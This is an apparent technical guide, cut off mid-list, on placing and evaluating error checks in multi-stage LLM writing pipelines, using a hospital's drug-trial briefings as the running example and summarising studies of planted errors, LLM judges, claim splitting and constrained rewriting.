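The figures for two checks assume that their misses are independent. This is optimistic if, for instance, the same pharmacist misreads the same table twice. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026), a mathematical model of when teams of agents help, reduces a checker's recall to allow for this. If *ρ* is the probability that the writer and the checker share the cause of a failure, a recall of *r* becomes *r*(1 − *ρ*). With a *ρ* of 0.4, a recall of 50% falls to 30%.

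Several checks can miss the same error when they rely on the same source. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, points out that when several agents receive the same wrong evidence, a large majority for an answer may reflect a single mistake. If the trial report is wrong, every comparison with it will miss the error.

Errors that every check misses matter most when a pipeline repeats the same check many times. Suppose the list starts with 1% of its claims false and goes through five rewrites, each of which corrupts 3%. A single check of the final text with 50% recall leaves about 8% false. Checking after every rewrite leaves about 2.9% if each check has an independent 50% chance of finding each remaining error. But if an error missed by one check is also missed by all the later ones, the five checks leave about 8%, the same as the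 single check.

The formulas also assume that somebody corrects every error a check finds. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. When an agent's own check correctly exposed an error, the agent repaired it only 49% of the time on average. If the hospital's rewriter repaired errors at that rate, a downstream check with 50% recall would remove only about a quarter of them. In the second case above, this would leave 3.75% of claims false, compared with 3.2% for the upstream check, so the upstream check would be the better choice in both cases.

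### An experiment with planted errors

Singh and Pawar (2026) provide the most direct evidence for boundary checks in *The Hallucination Snowball*. They built a four-agent pipeline that answers questions about companies' financial filings. A Researcher extracts figures, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a 300–500-word report, and a Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output, so the Reviewer never sees a filing.

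Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output for 140 questions, two or three per question. A program changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. They then tried to find the errors at each stage in two ways. GPT-4o, acting as a judge without access to the filings, looked for suspicious claims. A program also compared the numbers in the text with reference figures, which included the Researcher's output from before the errors went in.

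| Text checked | Errors found by the model judge | Errors found by the number matcher | Found by either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

For example, a wrong figure for Boeing's costs becomes a wrong growth rate, then a sentence about "significant cost headwinds". A checker would have to reverse the calculation to find the original mistake. The Reviewer altered little, so detection barely changed at the last step.

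Some of the decline may be harmless, though. The percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any wrong figures the Writer left out, which can no longer be found. In a later experiment with a different model, nearly 40% of the planted errors were absent from the final report even though nobody had checked anything.

That later experiment compared three arrangements. The first had no checks, the second ran a number matcher on the final report, and the third ran the same matcher after each of the first three agents and passed its corrections to the next agent.

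| Result | No checks | End check | Boundary checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of checks matters more than whether a team runs them. They recommend prioritizing the boundary after the Researcher, where the matcher caught 75.4% of the errors. It caught 51.7% at the next boundary and 10.7% at the last, and they consider 10.7% too few to justify a check there when resources are tight.

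The reduction from 60.7% to 16.2% is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion about timing.

All the errors were present before the first handoff, when they were still plain numbers, which is the ideal situation for an early check. The study didn't examine errors that the Writer introduced, which a check after the Researcher can't catch, so it measures what happens to *p* and leaves out *q*.

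The end check also had no power to correct anything. It ran after the last agent, and nobody acted on its findings. The reports in the first two columns should therefore differ only by chance, and the gap between 60.7% and 58.4% says nothing about the value of a final check. (The same applies to their quality scores. They differ by 0.28 points, more than the 0.23 points between no checks and boundary checks, so the boundary checks may not have lowered quality at all.)

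A final check can send work back for revision. In *FINNEXTASSIST*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a financial research system whose last stage tests whether each item has supporting evidence and whether related figures agree. It sends failing items back up to twice, then marks any that still fail as unsupported.

An end check might have done nearly as well as the boundary checks. In the first experiment, a similar matcher still found 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text. If an end check had found and fixed that share of the errors left in the unchecked reports, about 20% of the planted errors would have survived, close to the 16.2% with boundary checks. This estimate is rough because the two experiments used different models and some repairs would fail.

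The low figure for the last boundary, 10.7%, is also misleading. Judging by the confidence intervals, it is a share of all 346 errors, but only 24.6% of them were still in the text by then. The matcher therefore caught roughly 43% of the errors it could have caught. The same adjustment gives about 78% for the first boundary and 74% for the second, so detection did get harder at the end, but much less than the original figures suggest.

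Singh and Pawar also did not test the first boundary check alone. It flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the Analyst's output, perhaps because the Analyst ignored many of the corrections or repeated the wrong figures beside them. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second check. The correction may have worked because it was repeated.

The first check missed 85 of the 346 errors, and the two later checks found only 5 of those. Some of the 85 may have dropped out of the text before the later checks ran, but the result is still a good reason to doubt that identical checks miss errors independently. A team that adds a second check will probably gain more from a different method or a different person.

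The results support checking numbers early if the checker has reference figures and later stages act on the corrections. The matcher was also precise, with one false alarm in 266 interventions. Singh and Pawar acknowledge that they tested only a linear pipeline and only fairly large numerical errors. The study doesn't show how well early checks work on lost hedges or widened scope.

### Checking on a budget

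In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults throughout the pipeline and reached a different order of priority. They generated more than 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks. They then damaged one step at a time by changing its instructions, removing some of its context or replacing its output, and measured how much worse the final answer became.

Faults in the last step did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Later steps often corrected errors from the middle, but no step followed the last one to correct its errors. A misreading in the first step could spread to every later step. Among the middle steps, those that combined more inputs were more vulnerable. With enough money for *k* checks, Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the middle steps, starting with those that combine the most inputs.

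This order gave higher accuracy than random or evenly spaced checks on the same budget. The complete system, which also learns which type of checker suits each task, raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over no checking. Choosing where to check matters because a single check could use up to 53 times the resources of the step it checked. Ro and colleagues used small models and tasks with definite answers, so the size of the gain may not carry over to prose.

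The disagreement with Singh and Pawar is smaller than it looks, because every step could be at fault in Sherlock's experiments, whereas only the first was in theirs. Sherlock's order depends mainly on how much harm a fault does once it occurs, but a team also needs to know how often each step goes wrong. In deep research systems, the orchestrator caused from about half to all of the errors in the final report. A check is worth paying for if it covers a stage with many errors, finds a large share of them, and removes errors that would otherwise reach readers.

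Adding stages just to have more places to check is a poor idea, because an agent does worse when it receives a summary instead of the full history. Anchan and Sen call this the *handoff tax*. But an agent that carries a long history also becomes less reliable. Anchan and Sen had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, keep a running balance through ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They compared a single agent doing everything with a chain of agents that each handled five transactions and wrote a note for the next.

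The chain got the final balance right in 64%, 18% and 10% of the ledgers, compared with 49%, 4% and 0% for the single agent. The single agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its history was short and on about 71% when it was very long. A handoff reduced the next agent's chance of success by only about 3.5%, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero. The task favored handoffs because each note had to carry only a balance and some exact amounts. The model predicts that handoffs do more harm than good on short tasks, where the history is never long.

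Checks also use money that could be spent on the writing. In Anchan and Sen's model, a check with one retry is worth its cost only if the step then fails less often than it would with the same budget spent on the writer. Before paying for an extra model judge, the hospital should find out whether a better writing model would cost less and prevent more errors.

Adding checks also produces more false alarms. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of good claims, about 55% of briefings with 40 correct claims will have at least one false alarm. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tested boundary checks that her company sells, which compare each handoff with fixed rules such as the largest permitted discount. The checks stopped 94 runs across six simulated workflows, and 35 of those stops were false alarms. When Elina counted the false alarms as failed work, the checked pipelines scored below the unchecked ones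 in four of the six workflows. An earlier version of the paper reported gains in all six, because some of its scoring programs gave credit for any early stop.

The checks saved money when they stopped a faulty run early. Among the runs that finished or stopped for a genuine defect, the cost of model calls fell by 17–53% in four workflows. That fits Saltzer and colleagues' case for early checks, but only if the checks' rules are right.

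A lightweight check can also determine where to use a more resource-intensive one. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a method that learns which of several lightweight checkers to rely on when deciding whether to call a resource-intensive one. On reasoning tasks, it was more accurate and used fewer resources than relying on any single lightweight checker. Similarly, the hospital could have a model flag doubtful sentences for the pharmacist. The pharmacist should still spend some time on randomly chosen sentences, since the model won't flag an error that it shares with the writer.

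### Placing the checks in the hospital's pipeline

With enough money, the hospital could run six checks in this order:

| Check | Reference text | Errors it is meant to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A pharmacist reads the 40 statements | Trial report | Extraction errors |
| 2. A program compares the numbers in the English briefing | Signed list | Changed figures |
| 3. The pharmacist reads the English briefing | Signed list, and the trial report for anything not on it | Lost hedges, false combinations, omissions |
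| 4. Programs test the Spanish text's language and numbers | English briefing | Wrong language, changed figures |
| 5. A bilingual reviewer reads the Spanish briefing | English briefing and signed list | Translation errors, and errors left in the English |
| 6. A second pharmacist reads the riskiest sentences in both briefings, with the reviewer's help for the Spanish | Trial report | Errors that the signed list contained |

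The pharmacist should finish the English briefing before anyone translates it, because a later correction would have to go into both texts. Each reviewer also needs the authority to stop the briefing. *VReAct* (2026), a design for AI agents, makes this a condition of verification. The software enforces the checker's verdict, so the agent can't treat it as advice. For the hospital, this means nobody can publish either text until its reviewer has approved it.

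To decide which checks to cut, the hospital needs estimates of its own error rates. Suppose the rewriter and the translator each corrupt 3% of claims, the pharmacist finds 90% of the errors on the list, and the readers of the two briefings find 50% of the errors that their reference text can reveal. The next table leaves out the programs and the second pharmacist, and assumes that the checks miss errors independently. Without the list check there is no signed list, so the later readers have to use the trial report as their reference text.

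| Checks by people | English, 10% false at the start | Spanish, 10% false at the start | English, 2% false at the start | Spanish, 2% false at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List, English and Spanish | 2.5% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| English and Spanish only | 6.5% | 4.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| List and Spanish only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| List and English only | 2.5% | 5.5% | 1.7% | 4.7% |

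The second pharmacist's review is the first check to drop. After a thorough check of the list, only 1% of claims are inherited errors even in the worse case, and a reader with 50% recall would remove at most half of those.

The pharmacist can also save work by not verifying statements that the briefing won't use. If the model chooses its statements before it writes, the pharmacist can check only those against the trial report. This barely reduces accuracy, provided the pharmacist still skims the rest of the list for anything important the model left out.

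If money is still short, the choice depends on how many of the extraction model's statements are false. At 2%, the hospital can drop the list check and have the later readers work from the trial report, which raises the error rate by less than one percentage point in either language. At 10%, the same change raises the rate in English from 2.5% to 6.5%, so the hospital should keep the list check and have the later readers concentrate on doses, warnings, hedged results and sentences that combine several statements.

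The programs should stay in any case, since they cost almost nothing to run. A person should also always compare the riskiest sentences in each language with the signed list, or with the trial report if there is no list. Without the Spanish check, staff who read Spanish would receive about twice as many false claims as their colleagues, and an average over all readers would barely show this if few of the staff read Spanish. If the hospital can't afford a bilingual reviewer for the whole page, it can translate only the ten most important statements and pay for a check of those.

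## Checking the final text

Whether a person or a program checks the finished briefing, the steps are much the same. (Translated text needs some extra tests, described earlier.)

### Five steps on one sentence

Suppose the briefing contains this sentence:

> The drug reduces falls by 22% in older patients, although dizziness was more common with it.

Three statements on the signed list bear on it:

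The drug may reduce falls by 22% in adults over 65, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% fewer falls to 3% more. Dizziness was more common with the drug than with the placebo.

The check then runs as follows.

1. **Split the sentence into claims.** There are two: "The drug reduces falls by 22% in older patients" and "Dizziness was more common with it".
2. **Restore the context.** The second claim becomes "Dizziness was more common with the drug". The missing words must come from the briefing, because a checker that borrows them from the list may repair the claim it is about to test.
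3. **Find the source passages.** Statement 17 covers the first claim and statement 23 the second.
4. **Test entailment.** The claim about dizziness passes. The claim about falls fails twice, since "may reduce" doesn't entail "reduces", and "older patients" could include people of 60.
5. **Check in the other direction.** The checker goes back to the list, notes every condition attached to these results, and looks for each one in the briefing. The confidence interval in statement 18 is missing.

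Step 5 matters most after a correction. If an editor restores "may" and "adults over 65", every claim in the sentence passes step 4, but the reader still doesn't learn that the drug might have no effect. Someone then has to decide whether the briefing can omit the interval.

*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) automates the first four steps. GPT-4o splits a summary into claims and replaces the pronouns. Two small entailment models test the claims that the source addresses directly, and GPT-4o writes an argument for those that need inference. The summary passes only if every factual claim passes.

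A sentence about SriLankan Airlines shows why splitting claims before checking them matters. It described the airline's fleet as all Airbus, apart from a discontinued air-taxi service. The source confirmed that the air-taxi service had ended but gave no information about the rest of the fleet. A checker that evaluates the whole sentence at once will find a passage on the right airline that confirms a distinctive detail, and may well approve the sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring mistake. The model tended to approve a multi-part claim on partial evidence when the claim was not split.

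Step 3 can matter more than the choice of checker. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an AI assistant how much it would cost to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't give a cost, but one of them gave a range of $100–$300 per square foot. The reply looks careful, and a model judge that saw only the reply approved it all three times. The same judge caught the error when it could also read the passages.

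Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Giving the judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from 57–59% to 78–80%. (*Balanced accuracy* averages the share of bad texts that a checker flags and the share of good texts that it passes, so guessing scores 50%.) Showing them only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the recall. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

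### How accurate automatic checkers are

Teams can use either small models trained to test entailment or general language models prompted to act as judges. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares both on four sets of human-labelled summaries. The figures are balanced accuracy for whole summaries, and the last row is Vectara's FaithJudge method.

| Checker | Average of four datasets | FaithBench only |
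| --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM-2.1, a trained model with 110 million parameters | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a trained model with 7 billion | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 76.2% | 63.3% |
| o3-mini with human-labelled examples | – | 84.0% |

On FaithBench's deliberately hard articles, the trained models did only slightly better than guessing. The labelled examples made a large difference. With them, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 bad summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones (13%).

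However, that method suits a leaderboard better than a hospital. The judge learned from nine labelled summaries of the same article. The hospital would first have to label several draft briefings for each new list of statements, which is more work than checking one briefing by hand.

Newer judges are better, but they fail in different ways. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with several *decision models*, which return a verdict and a probability but no explanation. The table covers 2,675 responses that models had written from source documents:

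| Judge | Bad responses missed | Good responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |

GPT-6 Sol and the Decider are almost equally accurate, but they make very different errors. GPT-6 Sol finds nearly every bad response but also flags many good ones, while the Decider misses almost a third of the bad responses but is rarely wrong when it flags one.

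Precision, the share of flags that are right, also depends on how common errors are. About 35% of these responses were bad, so GPT-6 Sol's precision was 64% and the Decider's 92%. If only 5% were bad, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give precisions of 15% and 53%. When a rewriter rarely errs, most of a sensitive judge's flags are likely to be false alarms.

Some of those alarms may still be right. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people re-examine cases where a model disagreed with a benchmark's label, and concludes that fixed labels are a limited way to evaluate hallucination detection.

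A checker's accuracy can also depend on which model wrote the text. The responses in Liu and colleagues' test came from old models. The Decider's balanced accuracy was 85% on responses by Llama 2 but 54%, close to guessing, on those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-6 Sol scored about the same on both. A checker like the Decider that does well on a weak model's mistakes may be nearly useless on a stronger model's.

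Small checkers work better on text that stays close to its source. Kumar and colleagues built a checker around a small entailment model. On answers that stayed close to their source, it detected 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for a language model, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more, its balanced accuracy fell to 52%.

General judges can fail badly on unusual material. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested them on replies from a mental-health chatbot. GPT models missed 90.7% of the hallucinations. o3 caught every omission, but only 18.6% of the omissions it flagged were real.

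### The errors that checkers miss most

A single, subtle error is the hardest to find. In Liu and colleagues' test, the Decider flagged 96% of responses with at least three marked errors, 57% of those with one error, and 42% of those in which the annotators had classed every error as subtle. GPT-6 Sol flagged 91% of responses with one error and 78% of those with only subtle errors. A good rewriter's mistakes are mostly single and subtle, such as one missing "may" on an otherwise accurate page.

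Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, sort errors by kind. They had a model damage correct claims in nine set ways, and asked checkers to name the kind of error, if there was one. These are some of the scores without examples in the prompt:

| Kind of error | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong relation, or a forecast stated as fact | 64% | 80% | 71% |
| Wrong name or oversimplified term | 57% | 62% | 67% |
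| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 62% | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong pronoun, or two subjects merged into one | 42% | 44% | 38% |
| Reversed order or cause | 17% | 0% | 27% |
| Added information | 61% | 82% | 82% |
| No error | 41% | 80% | 54% |

Naming an error is harder than noticing it, so these scores understate how often the models would have flagged the claim. The row for reversed order or cause seems to rest on only about 30 examples, but its scores are far below the others for all three models. In the bottom row, GPT-5 found fault with most of the correct claims.

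Bai and colleagues trained their own checker, which scored above 90% on this benchmark. But its training examples came from the same procedure as the test examples. On an older dataset, it scored 77.2%, barely ahead of GPT-5's 76.5%.

Other tests also suggest that errors about time are hard to detect. In *LongNovel* (2026), which uses summaries of novels, GPT-5.2 identified 83% of the wrong numbers but only 36% of the errors about time. Missing content also seems hard to detect. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026), a small model trained on software bug reports was good at recognizing added and reordered content but worse at recognizing removals.

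A team that wants to track lost hedges needs a separate label for them. Pham, Le and Luu (2026) provide two labels in *GRACE* that would suit the hospital. An *overreaching claim* is stronger than its premises, as when it turns a possibility into a certainty, and a *rule violation* ignores a stated condition or exception. They derived these labels by clustering over 30,000 criticisms of models' reasoning, so the labels describe mistakes that models commonly make.

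### Splitting can alter a claim

Suppose a model splits statement 17 into "The drug may reduce falls", "The reduction is 22%" and "The reduction is in adults over 65". Only the first part keeps the hedge. The other two presuppose that the drug works, so a checker could reject a sentence that copies the list exactly. The checker could also accept a sentence it should reject, if the splitter drops a qualification that would have made a claim fail. As *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out, a bad split can produce the wrong verdict even if the checker judges every part correctly.

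*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that a split preserves truth. The damage may be small in practice. *VetScore* (2026) describes a hand check of 120 passages from answers to veterinary questions. Eleven splits (9%) had problems, and five of those slightly changed the meaning, but correcting them hardly moved the overall scores. Those scores average over many claims, though, and a 4% rate of altered meanings matters more to a hospital that wants to catch one missing word.

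Splitting a text into smaller parts doesn't always improve the check. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the smallest trained models were more accurate when they checked claim by claim, but GPT-4o and o3-mini did better when they checked the whole summary at once. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence and a reliable verdict. Otherwise, it can make no difference or make results worse. For this reason, Oomen and colleagues split only to roughly the size of a clause. A team can also test both the clauses and the whole sentence.

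The way a text is split into claims also affects its score. A briefing with one false claim is 90% correct if it is split into ten claims and 96% correct if it is split into 25. Belikova and Rykov (2026) therefore warn in *Mycelium* against comparing claim-level results from different splitting methods.

### Rewording can change the verdict

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a checker gives the same verdict when only the wording of a claim changes. They took claims from scientific papers and paired each with a table or figure that supports it and an altered one that refutes it. They then had a model reword the claims, for example to fix the grammar, impress reviewers or sound more cautious, and told it not to change the facts. Eleven open-weight models judged each version ten times, and the majority decided the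 verdict.

The verdict changed for 2.4–16.8% of claims, depending on the model and the rewording. Overall accuracy mostly held steady because the changes went in both directions. That is more reassuring to someone comparing two rewriters than to someone who needs the right verdict on one sentence.

Cautious wording had the most consistent effect, making all 11 models 2 to 9 percentage points more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted. Inserting a single word such as "approximately" or "seemingly" had a smaller effect in the same direction. In one extreme case, a model rejected a true claim in all ten runs, then accepted it in nine of ten after a rewrite changed "indicated" to "suggested" and altered some other wording.

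Part of this is reasonable, since "about 30%" is easier to support than "30%". When Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that put a hedge just before a number or comparison, the effect remained. But people who read samples of the remaining cautious rewrites thought about a fifth had changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues also don't report how often verdicts change when the same claim goes through twice, so some of the flips may be due to chance. The models were fairly small and had to read images, and a strong model comparing two short texts may be more consistent.

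A hospital can test whether its checker responds to style by running 100 claims through it twice unchanged and once reworded. If rewording changes more verdicts than repetition does, the checker is responding to style. Having a person review the claims with inconsistent verdicts is then an easy safeguard.

### Shared blind spots

If the same model writes and checks the briefing, it may accept "reduces" for the same reason it wrote it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on questions with known answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own family.

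*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a reviewer from another company helps catch errors in a model's output. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

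Other evidence suggests the family connection matters less. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign that judges favored answers from their own family in any of three families, although those judges were rating answer quality, not checking facts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges of different kinds, from different companies, repeated nearly all of one another's confident errors, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent.

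Liu and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often two judges, GPT-6 Sol and the Decider, are wrong about the same texts. Both misjudged the same 4% of responses written from sources. If their mistakes were unrelated, this would be only about 1%, given how often each misses errors and raises false alarms. The overlap was much larger for texts that contradict themselves, where both judges were wrong on half of the items that at least one of them misjudged.

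The hospital should therefore choose a checker based on its measured recall on errors made by the hospital's own rewriter. If two candidates are equally good, it is sensible to prefer one from a different model family than the rewriter, but that difference doesn't justify accepting a weaker checker.

### What human reviewers add

Someone still has to read the whole page, because claim-by-claim checks miss misleading order, emphasis and selection. *SoK* notes that a claim can follow from the evidence and still lead readers to infer more than the evidence supports. One way to test for this is to ask a nurse who hasn't seen the list to read the page and write down its recommendations and how certain they seem. The pharmacist can then compare those notes with the signed list.

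Checking by hand is slow, though. If a pharmacist takes two minutes to find the passage for a claim and compare the two, a briefing with 40 claims takes 80 minutes. The hospital should time this on its own material. Printing the relevant statement beside each sentence would probably save most of the searching.

Reviewers also disagree, and training seems to matter. Pham and colleagues taught four annotators a fixed set of labels. Working in pairs, the annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 on whether a reasoning step was faithful to its source, even though the steps came from texts on which model judges had disagreed. Wu and colleagues asked four researchers whether a rewrite kept the meaning of a claim, and the corresponding figure was 0.25. That figure is low partly because most rewrites were fine, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Another measure that allows for this gave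 0.71. But individual researchers reported a change of meaning in 4.7% to 32.7% of cases, so the choice of reviewer could affect the result more than the quality of the text does.

Sometimes reviewers disagree and both are right, because the sentence is ambiguous. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, give the example of a summary in which Angela Merkel spoke "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is unfaithful to its source if this means that Trump commented on both subjects, but faithful if it means that Merkel was reacting to his comments and, separately, to Brexit. A third reviewer wouldn't settle this, so it is better to rewrite the sentence, which readers could also misunderstand.

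Smooth writing makes errors harder to notice. Koupaee and colleagues report that fluent text often fools model judges, and people are probably vulnerable too. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, readers found texts more credible after a chain of rewrites had removed many of the facts. Koupaee and colleagues also found that a model told that a summary is unfaithful can often find a real error it would otherwise have missed. But a judge told to find fault will also invent some, so their system makes half of the judges begin by arguing that the summary is unfaithful and the other half that it is faithful. The hospital could similarly tell one reviewer to assume that the page contains a mistake, and plant mistakes so that the assumption is sometimes true.

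### Setting a threshold and estimating the errors left

Most automatic checkers produce a score, and the team decides how high a claim must score to pass. The scores can rarely be used as probabilities. GPT-6 Sol was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. A team should choose the passing score by comparing several thresholds on a few hundred claims that people have labelled.

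Suppose the hospital produces 100 briefings with 40 claims each, and 3% of the claims, or 120, are false. Suppose also that three thresholds give the same rates as Liu and colleagues' three judges. Those rates are for whole responses, so they are only illustrative here. A pharmacist spends two minutes on each flagged claim and corrects the false ones.

| Threshold | Claims flagged | False claims found | False claims left | Pharmacist's time |
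| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 206 | 82 | 38 | 7 hours |
| Medium | 654 | 95 | 25 | 22 hours |
| High | 1,230 | 113 | 7 | 41 hours |

At the low threshold, the pharmacist reads about 2.5 flagged claims for each error found. Above that threshold, finding each further error takes more than 30 extra readings, or over an hour of work. That may be worthwhile for a dose or a warning but not for the history of the drug, so the hospital could use the high threshold for doses and warnings and the low one for other claims. Even the low threshold would flag something in about 73% of correct briefings, so a flag should send the claim to the pharmacist instead of rejecting the page.

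In reality the hospital doesn't know that there are 120 false claims. It knows how many the check found, *F*, and has an estimate of the recall, *r*. The number left is then about

*F*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At the low threshold, *F* is 82 and *r* is 68.5%, which gives an estimate of 38 remaining false claims. The estimate is very sensitive to *r*. If the rewriter's errors are mostly subtle and the true recall is 42%, about 113 false claims remain, three times as many.

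The hospital can find out which figure is closer by having the pharmacist check 300 randomly chosen claims that passed. The sample should contain about three errors if there are 38 among the 3,794 passed claims, and about nine if there are 113.

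## Limiting what the rewriter can change and rechecking repairs

A briefing is easier to check if the rewriter has fewer ways to damage it. The hospital could restrict its rewriter in several ways, listed here from the most to the least restrictive:

| Constraint | What it guarantees | What it only encourages | Cost in readability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quote whole statements word for word | Every sentence is one the pharmacist approved | A fair selection in a sensible order | High, since the page reads like a list |
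| Fill in a template | The fixed wording stays as approved | A template that suits the result | High, since every result sounds the same |
| Lock numbers and names in placeholders | The locked items match the list | Accurate wording around them | Low |
| Require a source marker on every sentence | The reader can find a source passage for every sentence | A passage that supports the sentence | Low, apart from some clutter |
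| Tell the model to preserve the content | Nothing | Everything | None |

The marker requirement provides a guarantee only if a program rejects sentences without a valid marker. Otherwise it is just an instruction, and models don't always follow instructions. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve certainty, about 40% of the rewrites still changed it.

### When exact quotations mislead

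Quoting prevents swapped numbers and lost hedges within a sentence, but two quotations put together can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries of news articles, which sixteen programs had made entirely by copying sentences or parts of sentences. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

One article reported that an Indian army team planned to clear rubbish from Mount Everest, and mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died trying to climb the mountain. A summary copied the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" and followed it with another, "to clean up the trash". Every word came from the article, but a reader would think the climbers had died collecting rubbish.

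At most 5% of the summaries connected things falsely, as this one did, or made a word such as "that" refer to the wrong thing. Milder problems were more common. In 15.4% of the summaries, it was unclear what such a word referred to, and in 10.7%, a sentence began with a word like "but" when the text it answered was missing. These programs are old, and a current model would probably choose its extracts better, but it could still leave out text that a quotation depends on.

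The hospital can reduce this risk by making each statement on the list complete on its own and by requiring some statements to appear together. For example, it could let the rewriter use statement 17, on the 22% reduction, only if the rewriter also copies statement 18, which gives the confidence interval.

### Templates and placeholders

A template for trial results might read "The drug may reduce OUTCOME by NUMBER in GROUP". This would stop the rewriter from removing "may", but that word would be too weak for a result that a large trial had firmly established. The hospital would need a second template for such results, and somebody would have to choose between them.

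With placeholders, the model writes its own sentence but puts a code where the number belongs, and a program replaces the code with "22%". The model can't turn 22% into 32%, but it can still write "reduces" instead of "may reduce". The hospital could therefore have the program insert a longer phrase, such as "may reduce falls by 22% in adults over 65". This also protects the hedge and the age limit, but makes the writing somewhat stiffer.

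Placeholders need extra care in languages where words change their form. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes a program that fills in names in German notes and adjusts the grammar, for instance changing "Fehling" to "Fehlings" in the genitive. The model isn't involved in this step, so the exact form of each name is known.

A looser method lets the model write the number and checks it just before the reader sees it. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes that the model tag each number with the data record it came from. The display software compares the number with the record and adds a "verified" mark if they match. The matching rules can vary, so a drug dose might have to be identical while a growth rate of 5.7% could appear as 6%. Numbers without a tag never get the mark, even if they are correct, and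 the model can't fake the mark because the software adds it.

The mark covers only the number, because the software compares values and doesn't check the meaning of the sentence. The 22% in "Dizziness rose by 22%" could be marked as verified even if it came from the record on falls. Solatorio warns that users may think the mark guarantees more than it covers.

### CAMS: sources first, then sentences

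Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, presents a more elaborate system, CAMS, which summarizes several news articles about the same event. It works in five stages:

1. A model splits each article into short claims and copies the words that support each one. A program finds those words in the article and records their position. If it finds neither the words nor a close match, it discards the claim.
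2. The system merges claims that mean the same thing, so that one group of claims can point to several articles. An entailment model has to confirm that each claim follows from the other, which keeps "30 killed" apart from "47 killed". The system also links claims that contradict each other.
3. It selects groups that seem important, have good support in their quotations and don't repeat what it has already selected.
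4. A model writes the summary from the selected claims and ends every sentence with the codes of the groups it used.
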